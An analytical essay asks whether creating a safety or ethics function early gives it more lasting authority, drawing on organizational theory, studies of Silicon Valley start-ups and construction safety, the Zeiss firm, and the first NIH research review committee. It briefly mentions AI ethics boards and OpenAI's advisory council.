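# Does it matter when a research organization creates its safety function?

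## What counts as creating a safety function early or late?

A drug trial may injure its volunteers, a genome database may expose private facts about the families in it, and an AI model may help someone break into a hospital's computers. Most organizations that do research with such risks assign people to find the dangers, reduce them or stop the work that causes them. Those people and their procedures are the organization's safety function, which includes any ethics body with that task. In the United States, the most familiar such body is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve most research on people before it begins.

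Some research organizations set up a safety function at their founding. Others add one years later, often after an accident or because a new law requires it. Whether the early ones end up with more power, as seems natural to expect, depends on what we mean by "early" and "power," since both can mean several things. For example, a laboratory may have a safety clause in its charter from the first day but nobody working on safety until its third year.

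### What is and is not a safety function

A mission statement does not count as a safety function, which is a body that people can fund, consult or overrule. If a charter commits a laboratory to developing its technology safely but nobody has the job of checking, the laboratory has no safety function. The clause may still matter in court or in a boardroom dispute.

Groups that publish safety research are harder to classify. Such a group may study how to detect deception in AI models, and other laboratories may adopt its methods, even though it has no say over its own employer's next model. It is part of the safety function only if the organization also assigns it to review the organization's own projects.

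An advisory panel can inform a safety function, but setting up a panel does not count as creating that function, because somebody else makes the decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) cites Microsoft's Aether committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI. OpenAI has a council of outside experts on well-being. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* says the council advises on product, research and policy decisions, and the company is accountable for the choices. Hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. In early March 2026 the company postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical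 challenges also played a part. Outsiders cannot tell how much the advisers' warning against the mode influenced the decision.

A safety function doesn't have to be a single team, either. The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Under the code, those providers allocate responsibility for risk at five levels. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the first level as the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body, and the second as executive management.

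### Capability work and the three clocks

Capability work is the research that the organization exists to do. In an AI laboratory it is training models, and it begins with the first training run, which may come years before the first product. In a genome project it is sequencing DNA, and in a research hospital it is clinical studies on people, as distinct from ordinary treatment. A hospital may treat patients for a century before its first trial, but a review committee that it creates just before that trial still counts as early.

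That example already uses one clock and rejects another. Three are in common use:

- The founding clock counts from the organization's legal creation.
- The work clock counts from its first capability work.
- The harm clock counts from the first harm that the organization or the public recognizes as coming from the work.

Researchers who study new companies have faced the same difficulty. In *New Firm Gestation*, Miller and Reynolds (1992) examined almost 3,200 new firms in Minnesota and Pennsylvania and looked for four events that might count as a firm's birth: the founder's personal commitment, the first hiring, the first financing and the first sales. Not every firm reported all four, and the events came in every possible order. The process took three years or less for most firms, but ten for some. Miller and Reynolds concluded that estimates of firm survival vary widely in part because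 researchers choose different birthdates. *Origins of Organizations*, which draws on data from 591 entrepreneurs, treats founding as a series of activities, with legal establishment and operational startup as separate steps.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the choice of reference point can affect whether a safety function counts as early or late. The laboratory names safety in its charter in year 0, begins experiments in year 1 and hires safety staff in year 2. Its first recognized harm comes in year 4, and it gives the safety staff a veto over projects and releases in year 5.

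| Event | Founding clock | Work clock | Harm clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter names safety (year 0) | At founding | 1 year before | 4 years before |
| Laboratory hires safety staff (year 2) | 2 years after | 1 year after | 2 years before |
| Staff receive a veto (year 5) | 5 years after | 4 years after | 1 year after |

The charter clause is a mission statement, so the safety function dates from year 2. That is late on the work clock but early on the harm clock, and the function's veto came late on all three clocks. The laboratory could truthfully say that safety had been in its charter since the first day, even though nobody on the safety staff could stop an experiment during the first four years of experiments.

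Real bodies also develop in stages. *Specific Trends in Pediatric Ethical Decision-Making* describes the ethics committee of Akron Children's Hospital in Ohio, which advises on patient care. The committee has operated since 1985, but the hospital had no formal way to consult it on a case until 2001. One or two people then handled most consultations until 2014, when the committee grew to 27 professionals. Its creation could be dated to any of these three years.

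Measuring a safety function's timing from the organization's founding suits theories of imprinting, the lasting effect of conditions at an organization's birth. Measuring from the first recognized harm separates foresight from reaction, but a weak safety function may fail to notice harm, and an organization will look early for as long as it recognizes none. The start of capability work is the best default because, before then, there are no experiments to interrupt and no results that a research team stands to lose.

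### Authority, budget and veto

If early creation gives a safety function more power, the difference should appear in its authority, its budget and its veto.

Authority depends on who appoints the body's members, who has to hear them before deciding, and who can remove them. Charters, bylaws and organization charts usually contain this information. The relevant budget facts are the body's share of the organization's spending and who can cut it. NASA, the US space agency, had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s. The human space flight program, one of the programs whose reliability was at stake, paid for it. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organization charts, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report on the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 1967 three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test, and Congress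 then moved to establish an independent safety organization. The first office was early on the harm clock, but it did not last until the fire.

Assessing a veto requires knowing whether it exists, who can override it, and whether anyone has used it. Overrides are often easy to miss because they are in the rules on exceptions. A safety requirement does not bind a project manager who can waive it. In testimony that SpaceRef published, NASA's safety advisory panel noted that project and program managers traditionally had the authority to waive safety requirements. The panel wanted an independent safety organization to hold that power for critical requirements. The accident board, as quoted by NASA, similarly called for an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and waivers.

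Whether anyone has used a veto is harder to interpret. *Why Institutions Matter* (2015) studied companies that appointed ethics and compliance officers and found few reported transgressions both where the post had ample resources and where it had little. Good conduct explained the low numbers in the well-resourced firms, while in the others the explanation lay with the firm's stakeholders rather than its behavior. An unused veto is ambiguous in the same way, because research teams may avoid proposing what the body would refuse, or the body may refuse nothing.

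### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Formal authority may come from a contract, a corporate charter, custom or law. Differences in information can leave one person with formal authority and another with real authority.

In their model a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate proposes one. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Both probabilities rise with costly effort. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favorite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his favorite, which is worth on average a fraction α of B. Her expected payoff is therefore

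E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − her cost of finding out.

The middle term, (1 − E) × e, is the one that matters for safety functions. It is the probability that the subordinate decides even though he has no right to.

Suppose the superior is a safety board that can refuse releases, and the subordinate is a research team. The board understands one project in ten (E = 0.1), and the team understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). The board's judgment then settles 10 percent of cases, and the team's settles 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. In the other 9 percent, neither side knows enough and nothing goes ahead. The board has all of the formal authority but little real authority. Aghion and Tirole show that overload lowers E, and so does urgency, because the superior checks less thoroughly when a product's useful life is shorter.

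The argument depends on α being positive, which means that the team's favorite project is on average better for the board than no project. A board that expected an unexamined project to do more harm than good would reject it, so a lack of information would lead the board to stop work instead of approving it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a project goes ahead by default when the board has not finished its review.

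The model also implies that when a subordinate and a superior want very different things, a subordinate who can be overruled does better to keep early information to himself. A research team may therefore tell a safety board less if the board can veto its work.

### Woods's four tests

David Woods, who studies safety in complex systems at Ohio State University, reached a similar tension from accident investigations. He had given advice to the Columbia board, and congressional staff then asked him how one would actually design a safety organization. In reply, Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, set out four tests. The organization should be:

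- independent, with a voice that challenges senior management's assumptions about risk;
- involved in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting waivers and reviewing readiness;
- informed, because it actively gathers evidence on how people do the work in practice;
- informative, because it uses that evidence to redirect effort and money.

Woods stresses that these requirements conflict, because the more a safety body takes part in daily work, the more it learns and the less independent it becomes. He recommends that its funding bypass headquarters and that someone outside the normal chain of command choose its leaders and hold them to account. He also wants the body to control enough money to help managers fix what it finds. Otherwise it can only throw "cold water" on projects and has an "empty gun", with nothing to offer, when managers ask for help, so they learn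 to go around it. His tests are the most usable description of what real authority requires, but he derived them by reasoning about accidents, mostly NASA's, and did not measure whether organizations that pass them have fewer accidents.

Even a safety function that has existed since an organization's first day can get involved late in every project. In an interview for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a member of an AI ethics team said that product teams nearly always think about responsible AI at the very end of development. Product teams tend to repeatedly deprioritize ethics work that is not among their formal goals.

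### A scoring sheet

The outcomes and Woods's tests fit together in six items, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment and removal | Managers of the research control both | The chief executive controls both | People outside the chain of command control both |
| 2. Budget | No money of its own | Own budget, which executives can cut | A reserved share that executives cannot cut |
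| 3. Veto | None | Executives can override it | Executives cannot override it |
| 4. Involvement | Hears of projects after the decision | Comments shortly before release | Takes part from planning onward |
| 5. Information | Relies on what project teams report | Can demand records | Can inspect or test the work itself |
| 6. Effect | No documented change to a project | Documented changes | Documented stop or delay against research managers' wishes |

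Items 1 to 3 measure formal authority and can usually be scored from founding documents and rules. Items 4 to 6 measure real authority and require minutes, testimony or reporting. The two subtotals, each out of 6, should stay separate because a single total would hide decoupling, in which a policy or committee exists but does not affect the work it is supposed to govern. A body that scores 6 for formal authority and 0 for real authority is an example. Where evidence is missing, a blank is more accurate than a zero. The items have equal weights for convenience, and the budget share should be noted beside its score, since protecting 1 percent of a budget is different from protecting 20 percent.

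Suppose the invented laboratory's research director hires the safety staff in year 2, pays them from his budget and can dismiss them. They sit in planning meetings, can demand records and have changed two experiments. They score 0 for formal authority and 4 for real authority. In year 5 they gain a veto that the chief executive can override, and their formal score rises to 1. The sheet contains no dates, so a safety body gets no points for being created early.

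### Has anyone measured the effect of timing?

No published study seems to have tested whether a safety function ends up with more authority, money or veto power when an organization creates it before its capability work rather than after. The closest research measures something related. A direct test could exist under other terms, since hospitals, builders and AI companies use different names for safety functions.

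The closest research on early and late safety work comes from construction. Safety specialists in that field often cite a curve, proposed by R. Szymberski in 1997, in which the ability to influence safety falls steeply between a project's first concept and the start of building. Lingard, Saunders and colleagues tested this in *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*, using 43 pieces of work, such as roofs and foundations, from 23 projects in Australasia and the United States. They scored each safety measure from 1, for protective equipment, to 5, for removing the hazard. Average scores were higher where project teams chose a larger share of the measures before construction, with a strong correlation of 0.737.

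The result is plausible, because a designer can remove a hazard that a site manager can only fence off. But the correlation combines Australian cases, which averaged 3.69, with American ones, which averaged 2.48. Unlike American law, Australian law requires designers to consider safety. If the Australian teams also decided earlier, the law could explain part of the pattern. Karakhan, Rajendran and Gambatese (2018), in *Validation of Time-Safety Influence Curve Using Empirical Safety and Injury Data*, avoided the national difference by using 64 American projects, and found that the timing of safety input correlated with the rate of incidents. But builders who care more about safety may both start earlier and work more carefully. Both studies concern decisions within a project, not the age or power of a safety body.

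Studies of safety bodies tend to leave out when the bodies were created. *Safety on Large Building Construction Projects* found that Canadian companies with a full-time safety officer had better safety performance than those without one, but it did not compare companies by when they created the post. Such dates would be fairly easy to collect. The survey in *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Japan* asked hospitals what year they established their ethics committees, in order to follow trends. A study that compares such dates with a measure of the bodies' power is missing.

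*The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* (2015) examines the order in which companies adopt the parts of an ethics program. The best sequence began with a code of ethics, followed by training, accountability policies, monitoring, and procedures for investigation, with the ethics office sixth. This is mild evidence that a dedicated body need not always come first, although the study did not cover when any of these steps happened relative to the company's main work.

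The most relevant evidence comes from *Organizational Susceptibility to Institutional Complexity* (Chandler, 2014), which followed companies' adoption of the ethics and compliance officer from 1990 to 2008. Events that affected the whole field determined when firms created the post, while events at each firm determined how much it spent on it. A company could therefore appoint an officer early because its peers were doing so but give the officer little money, or appoint one late and fund a serious department after a crisis of its own. If research organizations behave the same way, the timing and strength of a safety function have partly separate causes.

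## Why would the order matter, and what do studies of young firms show?

There are good reasons to expect the order to matter, even if the timing and strength of a safety function have partly separate causes. Sociologists, political scientists and government budget researchers have all noticed that what an organization does first tends to stay, though they explain it differently.

### How an early choice could last

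Arthur Stinchcombe, an American sociologist, argued in 1965 that organizations keep features of the period in which they were founded. Builders, for example, still divided their work among separate crafts, as they had before factories existed. Researchers now call this imprinting. *Historicizing Entrepreneurial Imprinting* (Favero, Finotto and Moretti, 2016) quotes a definition from a review by Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik: during a short period when it is easy to influence, an organization takes on features of its surroundings, and it keeps them even after the surroundings change greatly.

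An organization is easy to shape when it is founded, but it can become so again whenever events force it to change or make it willing to. The imprint of an earlier period can also fade, for instance after a change of management or a run of poor results. A laboratory that has just had a serious accident may therefore be as easy to shape as a new one.

Favero and colleagues criticize much of the research for assuming imprinting without explaining it. But Alexy, Poetz and colleagues point out in *Adaptation or Persistence?* (2021) that Stinchcombe himself expected founding designs to last only while nobody had found a better one, or while scarce resources, vested interests or outside pressure hindered change.

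Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that organizations can be rigid even if no one in them is attached to tradition. Funders, customers and courts prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Organizations manage this by doing things the same way each time, which also makes them hard to change, so the ones that survive are disproportionately rigid. Hannan and Freeman called this tendency structural inertia. They expected it to be greatest in an organization's core: its stated goals, lines of authority, basic technology and the kind of customers it serves.

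Giving a safety body a veto changes an organization's core, because it changes who has authority over projects. An organization can add an advisory panel without changing its core or disturbing much else. If Hannan and Freeman are right, safety functions created late should therefore more often be advisory.

In a 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson drew on the economic idea of increasing returns, which is one source of path dependence. Each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive than switching, because people have already paid the set-up costs, learned the routines, fitted their work to everyone else's and come to expect more of the same. A laboratory that starts a safety log of its experiments in its first week has perhaps ten experiments to enter, and researchers then build their tools around the log and teach it to new colleagues. A laboratory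 that wants the same log five years later has to convert thousands of records and persuade people to give up software they like. But a badly designed log would be just as hard to replace, because increasing returns entrench whatever came first, good or bad.

Budgets have a similar tendency. Aaron Wildavsky, who studied the US federal budget in the 1960s, found that officials seldom reconsider a program from zero and instead argue about the increase over last year's amount. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 million of its $40 million budget on safety, or 5 percent, and raises every department's budget by 10 percent a year. After ten years the safety budget is about $5.2 million, but still 5 percent of the total. To reach 20 percent in those ten years, the head of safety would have to win an increase of almost 29 percent every year while the rest of the budget grew by 10 percent.

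### Hiring as an urn

Hiring may also preserve an organization's early balance, since the people already there write the job descriptions, recommend their friends and interview the candidates. A model called Pólya's urn, after the mathematician George Pólya, makes it possible to work out how much this could matter. Suppose a laboratory has *s* safety posts and *c* capability posts. Whenever it adds a post, it picks one of its existing posts at random and copies the type. The probability that the next post is in safety is then

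s / (s + c).

Suppose a laboratory starts with one safety post and one capability post. The first new post is equally likely to be either type. If it is in safety, two of the three posts are now safety posts, and the probability that the next one is in safety rises to 2/3. The probability of two new safety posts in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Two new capability posts in a row also have a probability of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of new posts, every possible split between the two types is equally likely.

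In the long run, the safety share settles at a level that depends partly on luck. That level follows a beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of each type of post. If a laboratory starts with one post of each type, the distribution is Beta(1,1), which is flat. The average final share is then 50 percent, but the laboratory is as likely to end up near 3 percent as near 50 percent.

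Starting with one safety post and 19 capability posts gives a Beta(1,19) distribution for the final share of safety posts. The average share is 5 percent, and the chance that it ends above *x* is (1 − *x*)^19. For 20 percent, that chance is 0.8^19, or about 1.4 percent.

| Safety and capability posts at the start | Average final safety share | Chance of ending above 20% | Chance of ending below 5% |
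|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| 1 and 19 | 5% | 1.4% | 62% |
| 19 and 19 | 50% | Over 99.9% | Practically none |

The model contains no dates, so an early start helps only because one post is a large share of a small laboratory. A laboratory that waits until it has 19 capability posts can reach the same average as the early starter, but it has to create 19 safety posts at once. Its result is then far more predictable, because a few chance hires can no longer determine the outcome. On this model, the main reason to start early is that it takes fewer safety posts.

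Copying also never increases the average share of safety posts. With one safety post in 20, the expected number after the next hire is 1.05 in 21, which is still 5 percent. Under this process, a single safety post created in an established laboratory would grow into a department only by luck.

Real managers can set a hiring target instead of copying. Suppose the managers of the 20-person laboratory aim to give safety 20 percent of posts, and they apply this target to half of all new posts and leave the rest to copying. By the time the laboratory has 2,000 posts, the average safety share has risen from 5 percent to about 18.5 percent. If they apply the target to only one new post in ten, the share reaches about 10.5 percent. A hiring target can thus largely undo a late start, though slowly if managers apply it to few new posts. The urn also leaves out resignations and layoffs, which can remove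 a small team within a month.

### A century of precision at Zeiss

The history of the German optical instrument maker Carl Zeiss shows how such habits pass from one generation to the next. Zeiss founded the firm in Jena in 1846 and insisted on precision from the start. On one of his rounds in the mid-1880s, he examined the microscope stands a worker had made, had him carry them to an anvil and smashed them one by one with a hammer, after which the worker left the firm.

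Ernst Abbe, a physicist, joined Zeiss in 1866, and by 1872 he had developed a theory that let the firm design microscopes by calculation instead of trial and error. He invented instruments for measuring and testing parts, and in 1890 he set up a department to supply such instruments to the workshops. A later measurement department checked whether finished products were within tolerance. This later department was the closest thing at the firm to a safety function, because its staff checked other people's work.

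Abbe also taught his methods in person. He questioned one new assistant, Max Fischer, about everything Fischer had done, including how each of his letters would affect its reader. These sessions took two hours a day for two years, and Abbe ended them abruptly once he was satisfied that Fischer would handle business as he himself would.

Much of this survived the Second World War, even though the firm lost its patent documents, its technical drawings and many of its employees, and split in 1945 into an East German and a West German company. Both companies set up measurement units again, and the western one did so at the very beginning, on the Jena model. Four decades later the two were still patenting in much the same fields, with a correlation of 0.93 across technology classes, though one worked in a planned economy and the other in a market economy. Abbe had written the firm's principles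 into the statutes of the foundation that owned it, but East Germany suspended those statutes in 1948, so their legal force cannot fully explain the resemblance.

Abbe arrived 20 years after the firm's founding, but he had his methods in place before it changed from craft work to mass manufacture. The firm had fewer than 40 employees in 1872 and more than 350 by 1889, and the statutes he wrote in the 1890s put into words what he had already practiced for two decades. His case is closer to the work clock than the founding clock, and it fits the idea that an organization can have more than one impressionable period.

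Scholars study Zeiss because it changed so little, so the case can help show how persistence works but not how common it is. Precision also helped to sell microscopes, while a safety function may have no similar commercial benefit.

### What founders' plans did in Silicon Valley

The main evidence on more ordinary firms comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed over 170 Silicon Valley start-ups, according to Stanford's business school. Its researchers asked how founders thought about employing people and sorted the answers into models. Under the "star" model, a firm looks for exceptional talent and gives it freedom. The "commitment" model relies on strong bonds between employees and the firm, and the "engineering" model on interesting technical work and the judgment of colleagues. The "factory" model offers money in return for closely supervised work.

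Hannan, Burton and Baron (1996) examined 100 of these young companies in *Inertia and Change in the Early Years*. At founding, the firms' employment models matched their business strategies well. The match then deteriorated because firms changed their models, and the star and commitment models proved less stable than the other two. Yet firms that began with one of those two less stable models were more likely to replace the founding chief executive with someone from outside the founding team and to sell shares to the public. A founding choice can thus influence a firm even if the firm later abandons it. Similarly, a laboratory's original safety team might affect whom the laboratory attracts and what its staff expect, even if the team later disappears.

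Other traces of the founders' original models lasted longer. Alexy and colleagues report that research from the same project linked those models to later decisions about pay, control and hiring, and to how much administration the firms built up.

Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found in *Labor Pains* that employees left at higher rates after leaders changed the employment model, and that these departures harmed the firm. Among young Silicon Valley technology companies, such a change also increased the risk of failure and slowed the growth of market value. Hiring a chief executive from outside also slowed growth in market value, but had no appreciable effect on the risk of failure. This supports Hannan and Freeman's view that changes to an organization's core are the dangerous ones, although firms already in difficulty may be more likely to change their model.

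If the pattern extends to research laboratories, researchers might leave if safety staff gain real power over projects long after the founding, because they joined under different terms. That risk might deter a chief executive who otherwise favors the change. Abolishing a safety function that dates from a laboratory's founding could likewise drive out the people who joined because of it.

### Missing positions and first holders

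The most direct evidence on whether an organization should create a position early comes from *Founding the Future* (Beckman and Burton, 2008). The study compared the functions firms had at founding, such as finance, marketing and operations, with those they had later, up to when they went public. Firms that started with a limited range of positions were less likely ever to develop a complete set. Founding teams with narrow experience also had trouble adding the kinds of expertise they lacked.

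Beckman and Burton then asked whether it was enough to create a position and find a suitable person later. They compared how quickly firms obtained venture capital and went public. Firms with more complete structures at founding went public sooner, and those whose founders had broad experience obtained venture capital sooner. Neither advantage substituted for the other, and the firms that did best had both. They concluded that creating positions as "placeholders", to be filled with more experienced people later, was not obviously a way to succeed.

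A laboratory might appoint a junior researcher as head of safety in its first month, intending to recruit someone senior after the next round of investment. Beckman and Burton's evidence suggests that creating the position early would make a later safety department somewhat more likely but would not make up for the missing experience. However, they measured success in financial terms, and a head of safety who delays a release could be doing the job well even if the delay makes the company slower to go public.

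The first person to hold a position also affects how long their successors stay. In young firms, when the first holder had an unusual background for the job, all the successors tended to leave sooner. Those who stayed longest had a conventional background for the position and also resembled its first holder. People who resembled the first holder were less likely to leave even if their background was unusual for their profession, so the firm's own history mattered more than outside expectations.

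A laboratory whose first head of safety came from public relations may therefore find it hard to keep an engineer in the post, even though most people would consider an engineer better suited to it. Colleagues will be used to a head of safety who drafts statements, and may resent one who asks to see experimental data. This is an inference from studies of finance chiefs and sales directors, but it is a reason to consider whom a laboratory appoints as well as when.

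Founding conditions made some paths easier for Silicon Valley firms, but later changes to the original team also affected how they did. Stanford GSB reports that adding people to the top management team and the departure of the founder both increased the likelihood that a company would go public.

### When an early mission costs money

In this literature, the closest parallel to a safety function is the social mission of a company that must also earn revenue. In *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, Battilana, Sengul and colleagues (2015) studied French work integration social enterprises, which sell goods or services and employ people who have had difficulty finding work. Using data from 2003 to 2007, they examined whether a founding team's early emphasis on the social mission mattered.

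It did, in two opposite ways. An early social emphasis directly improved social performance. It also lowered economic productivity, and since productivity itself helps an enterprise to achieve its social aims, this took away part of the gain. If early emphasis adds *d* to social performance directly and lowers productivity by *a*, and each unit of productivity is worth *b* in social performance, the total effect is

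d − a × b.

With invented values of 10 for *d*, 4 for *a* and 1.5 for *b*, a firm keeps 4 of its 10 points. If productivity mattered twice as much, the firm would be 2 points worse off than without the early emphasis.

An AI laboratory that depends on investors could face the same problem. A strong safety function delays some releases, which reduces the revenue that pays the safety staff. How serious this is depends on where the money comes from. A publicly funded genome project sells nothing, so the second term may be close to zero, while for a start-up with six months of cash it may be larger than the first.

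Battilana and colleagues also compared individual enterprises to see how some limited the damage. An effective approach was to give social and commercial work to separate groups and create what they call "spaces of negotiation", where members of both groups discussed the trade-offs they faced. This partly solves Woods's problem that a safety body becomes less independent the more it takes part in daily work. Separation protects the safety group's independence, while regular meetings keep its members informed.

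Such arrangements need upkeep, even when the commitment is made early. Digital Divide Data committed early to both a social and a business mission, and its leaders sustained the two over a decade by continually adapting what each meant and how staff pursued it.

### Changing structures, lasting principles

Well-known firms differ in whether they have kept their founding designs. GitHub, a software company, had no bosses for its first seven years and let workers choose their own tasks. In 2015 it introduced managers, several layers of hierarchy and standard job titles. Valve, which makes computer games, also began without managers and has kept that design for more than two decades.

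Alexy and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile such cases after following eight young information technology ventures, most of them connected with business incubators at two European universities. They interviewed 15 founders in 21 sessions, collected documents and asked the founders to lay out their organizations with paper cards. The researchers photographed the layouts and brought them back to later interviews. They identified 121 occasions when feedback from inside or outside a venture gave its founders a reason to reconsider how it was organized.

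Nearly all of the 121 led to a change in at least one practical arrangement, such as who did which task or how people exchanged information. Founders' principles were much more durable. For instance, a founder who believed that people should coordinate face to face wherever possible could move from weekly meetings to daily ones without giving up that belief. Many founders held on to a principle for almost ideological reasons even when the feedback went against it. Others reinterpreted it to fit the new arrangement. Founders replaced their principles in only two cases, adopting ideas that other members of the organization already held but had not pressed.

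This suggests that the formal structure of a safety function is the part most likely to change. A review committee may become a department, then a single officer, then a committee again. A founder's belief that nobody should approve their own experiments could survive all of these changes, and so could a belief that review wastes researchers' time. If the founders believe review is a waste of time, an early committee may not have much effect. The two exceptional cases also suggest that a late safety function is more likely to succeed if some of the founders or senior staff wanted one all along.

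The evidence only weakly supports conclusions about what happens over decades. None of the ventures was more than two years old when the researchers began. The finding that the principles stayed stable also rests partly on the founders' own impressions, and people like to think that they have kept their principles.

### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and jobs depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of early safety work tend to cite the difficulty of making changes late. But the dilemma also supports an objection to their view, because a safety function created before the research begins has to guess at the dangers.

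Suppose a laboratory studies plant viruses. Its founders once lost a building to a fire, so they appoint an expert in chemical storage as their first head of safety. She writes the rules, trains the staff and hires two more chemists. Three years later, it becomes clear that the main danger is a virus that could escape and infect crops. The safety function now has the wrong skills, and this mistake lasts for the same reasons that an early start does. If the findings on the first holders of a job apply, a plant pathologist who succeeds her may not stay long. The founders might have chosen better if they had waited a year.

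Waiting helps only if someone is looking for harm in the meantime, though. Knowledge of dangers comes partly from people whose job is to find them, and a laboratory without such people may not learn about the virus until a farmer reports it. Early appointments can also be easier to correct than early rules. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse easily if they turn out to be wrong. Following his advice would mean giving safety staff broad powers from the beginning, such as the right to see records and to interrupt an experiment, while leaving the list of dangers open and reviewing the necessary skills every year or two. But broad powers are vague, so research managers are likely to dispute what they cover the first time someone uses them.

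### Late adoption and decoupling

Sociologists have a different reason to think timing matters, which is that early and late adopters of a practice may have different motives. In 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker published a study of how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Under these rules, officials got their posts by examination instead of political favor. Where a state required the rules, its cities adopted them quickly whatever their circumstances. Elsewhere, the early adopters were cities whose characteristics gave them their own reasons to want the reform. Those characteristics predicted adoption less well as the decades passed. Late adopters seemed to want the rules because a proper city government was by then supposed to have them.

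In 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained that an organization may create an office or procedure for the sake of legitimacy, because outsiders expect it. Following the procedure strictly would interfere with the work, so managers keep the two apart, avoid close inspection and assume in public that everyone is acting in good faith, a practice called decoupling. In a research organization, an ethics committee might meet every month and keep minutes but see projects only when the results are ready for publication.

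Tolbert and Zucker's clock starts when a practice first appears in the field, whatever the age of the organization, so it differs from the founding, work and harm clocks. Together these arguments seem to favor early safety functions, because organizations that adopt a practice early need it and those that adopt it late want the appearance, but an organization can be early on one clock and late on another. An AI laboratory that opens this year with a safety team is early by its own history but late in its industry, and it may have the team because investors and recruits would ask awkward questions if it did not. The reverse is true of an old institute that devises a new kind of review after ten years of experiments.

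If decoupling depends mainly on motive, how early in the field's history an organization created its safety function should predict decoupling better than the organization's age at the time. Founding a laboratory with a safety function was a stronger sign of conviction when hardly anyone else did it. Late adopters, however, can copy a design that others have already tried. A wish for legitimacy also doesn't prove that a safety function is ineffective, and Tolbert and Zucker measured only whether cities adopted the rules, not how the rules then affected hiring.

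### What carries over to a safety function

None of the studies of young firms recorded whether a firm had safety staff or whether those staff could stop a project. Beckman and Burton's finding probably applies best to safety, because the difficulty of adding a missing kind of expertise does not seem limited to finance or marketing. People who have never worked with a safety specialist may not know how to recognize a good one.

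The finding that early choices persist is harder to apply to a safety function, because they usually need people with influence to defend them. Favero and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Warren Boeker in which whether a firm's founding strategy survived depended on how much influence the department most closely tied to it had, and on how much of the firm its founding managers still owned. They also cite research on companies that had gone public, in which founders had more influence if they were still chief executive. An engineering department in a technology company has influence almost automatically, because the company has nothing to sell without it. Safety staff can claim credit for accidents that did not happen, which is a weaker argument in a dispute over money. An early safety function is therefore likely to last less well than an early engineering culture, and to depend more on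 whether the founders who wanted it still control the organization.

Growth does not dilute a veto. A safety board with an absolute veto over releases has the same right in a laboratory of 2,000 people as in one of 20, but growth erodes its ability to use that right well. Suppose the board can examine ten projects a year properly. If the laboratory starts with 20 projects, the board understands half of them. When the laboratory has 200, the board understands 5 percent. If it lets the others through on the research teams' word, the teams have gained most of the real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, although nobody has changed a rule. To keep examining half the projects, the board would need ten times its original capacity, and whether it gets that depends on hiring and budget decisions that its veto does not cover.

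## Did the first research ethics committees have more power than those added later?

The Clinical Center, a research hospital that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, opened near Washington in 1953, apparently had the first American committee to review the ethics of research on people. That committee could not veto studies. Most universities and ordinary hospitals added such committees later, when their researchers had been experimenting on patients for years. Those later committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), can refuse a study, and nobody at the institution can overrule them. Their veto keeps its legal force as the institution grows.

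### A hospital built for experiments

Scientists and administrators first wrote rules on the treatment of research subjects while preparing to open the Clinical Center, according to the Office of NIH History's description of the sociologist Laura Stark's work. The center admitted its first patient in July 1953, according to NIH's *Beacon of Hope*, but the policy that the director of NIH approved is dated November 17, four months later. By mid-January patients occupied 115 beds.

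The committee was therefore created early relative to the hospital's founding, but slightly late relative to the start of the hospital's work. NIH had already studied patients elsewhere. The National Cancer Institute, one of NIH's research institutes, had set up a clinic at a university hospital in Washington in 1949, and nine of the first 23 patients on one Clinical Center ward came from that clinic.

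At meetings in December 1949, the institutes' directors had also given the institutes responsibility for both research and patient care in the new hospital, leaving its central management with shared services such as meals and social work. According to NIH, the arrangement reflected investigators' need for freedom from administrative restraint. A central committee that could stop any project would have conflicted with that arrangement.

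### The policy of November 17, 1953

The policy survives with the charter of the hospital's Medical Board, its main policy committee, in NIH's *Organization, Functions and Authority of the Medical Board* (1953). It set out the following procedure:

1. The principal investigator had primary responsibility for designing and conducting the research.
2. If he planned a procedure that was unestablished, nonstandard or unusually hazardous, he had to submit it for "group consideration" before he began. Other projects did not need it.
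3. A committee "or other mechanism" in his institute reviewed hazardous plans. It could recommend that the institute's director approve the plan, disapprove it or refer it to the Medical Board. NIH expected most cases to end there.
4. The Medical Board's Clinical Research Committee, a group of experts, advised on the cases that directors referred to it.
5. The committee's recommendations went through the Medical Board to the institute and to the director of NIH, for his "information or advice".

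The charter made all of the Medical Board's actions advisory to the director of NIH. The director also named the board's members, some of whom the institute directors had nominated.

The policy left it to judgment in each case whether a procedure was unusual, so much depended on the investigator, who had to point out that he was planning one. Other provisions were meant to close some loopholes. Hazard included the danger of withholding or delaying an established treatment, as well as direct injury. An investigator also could not avoid review merely because published reports described the same technique without known harm.

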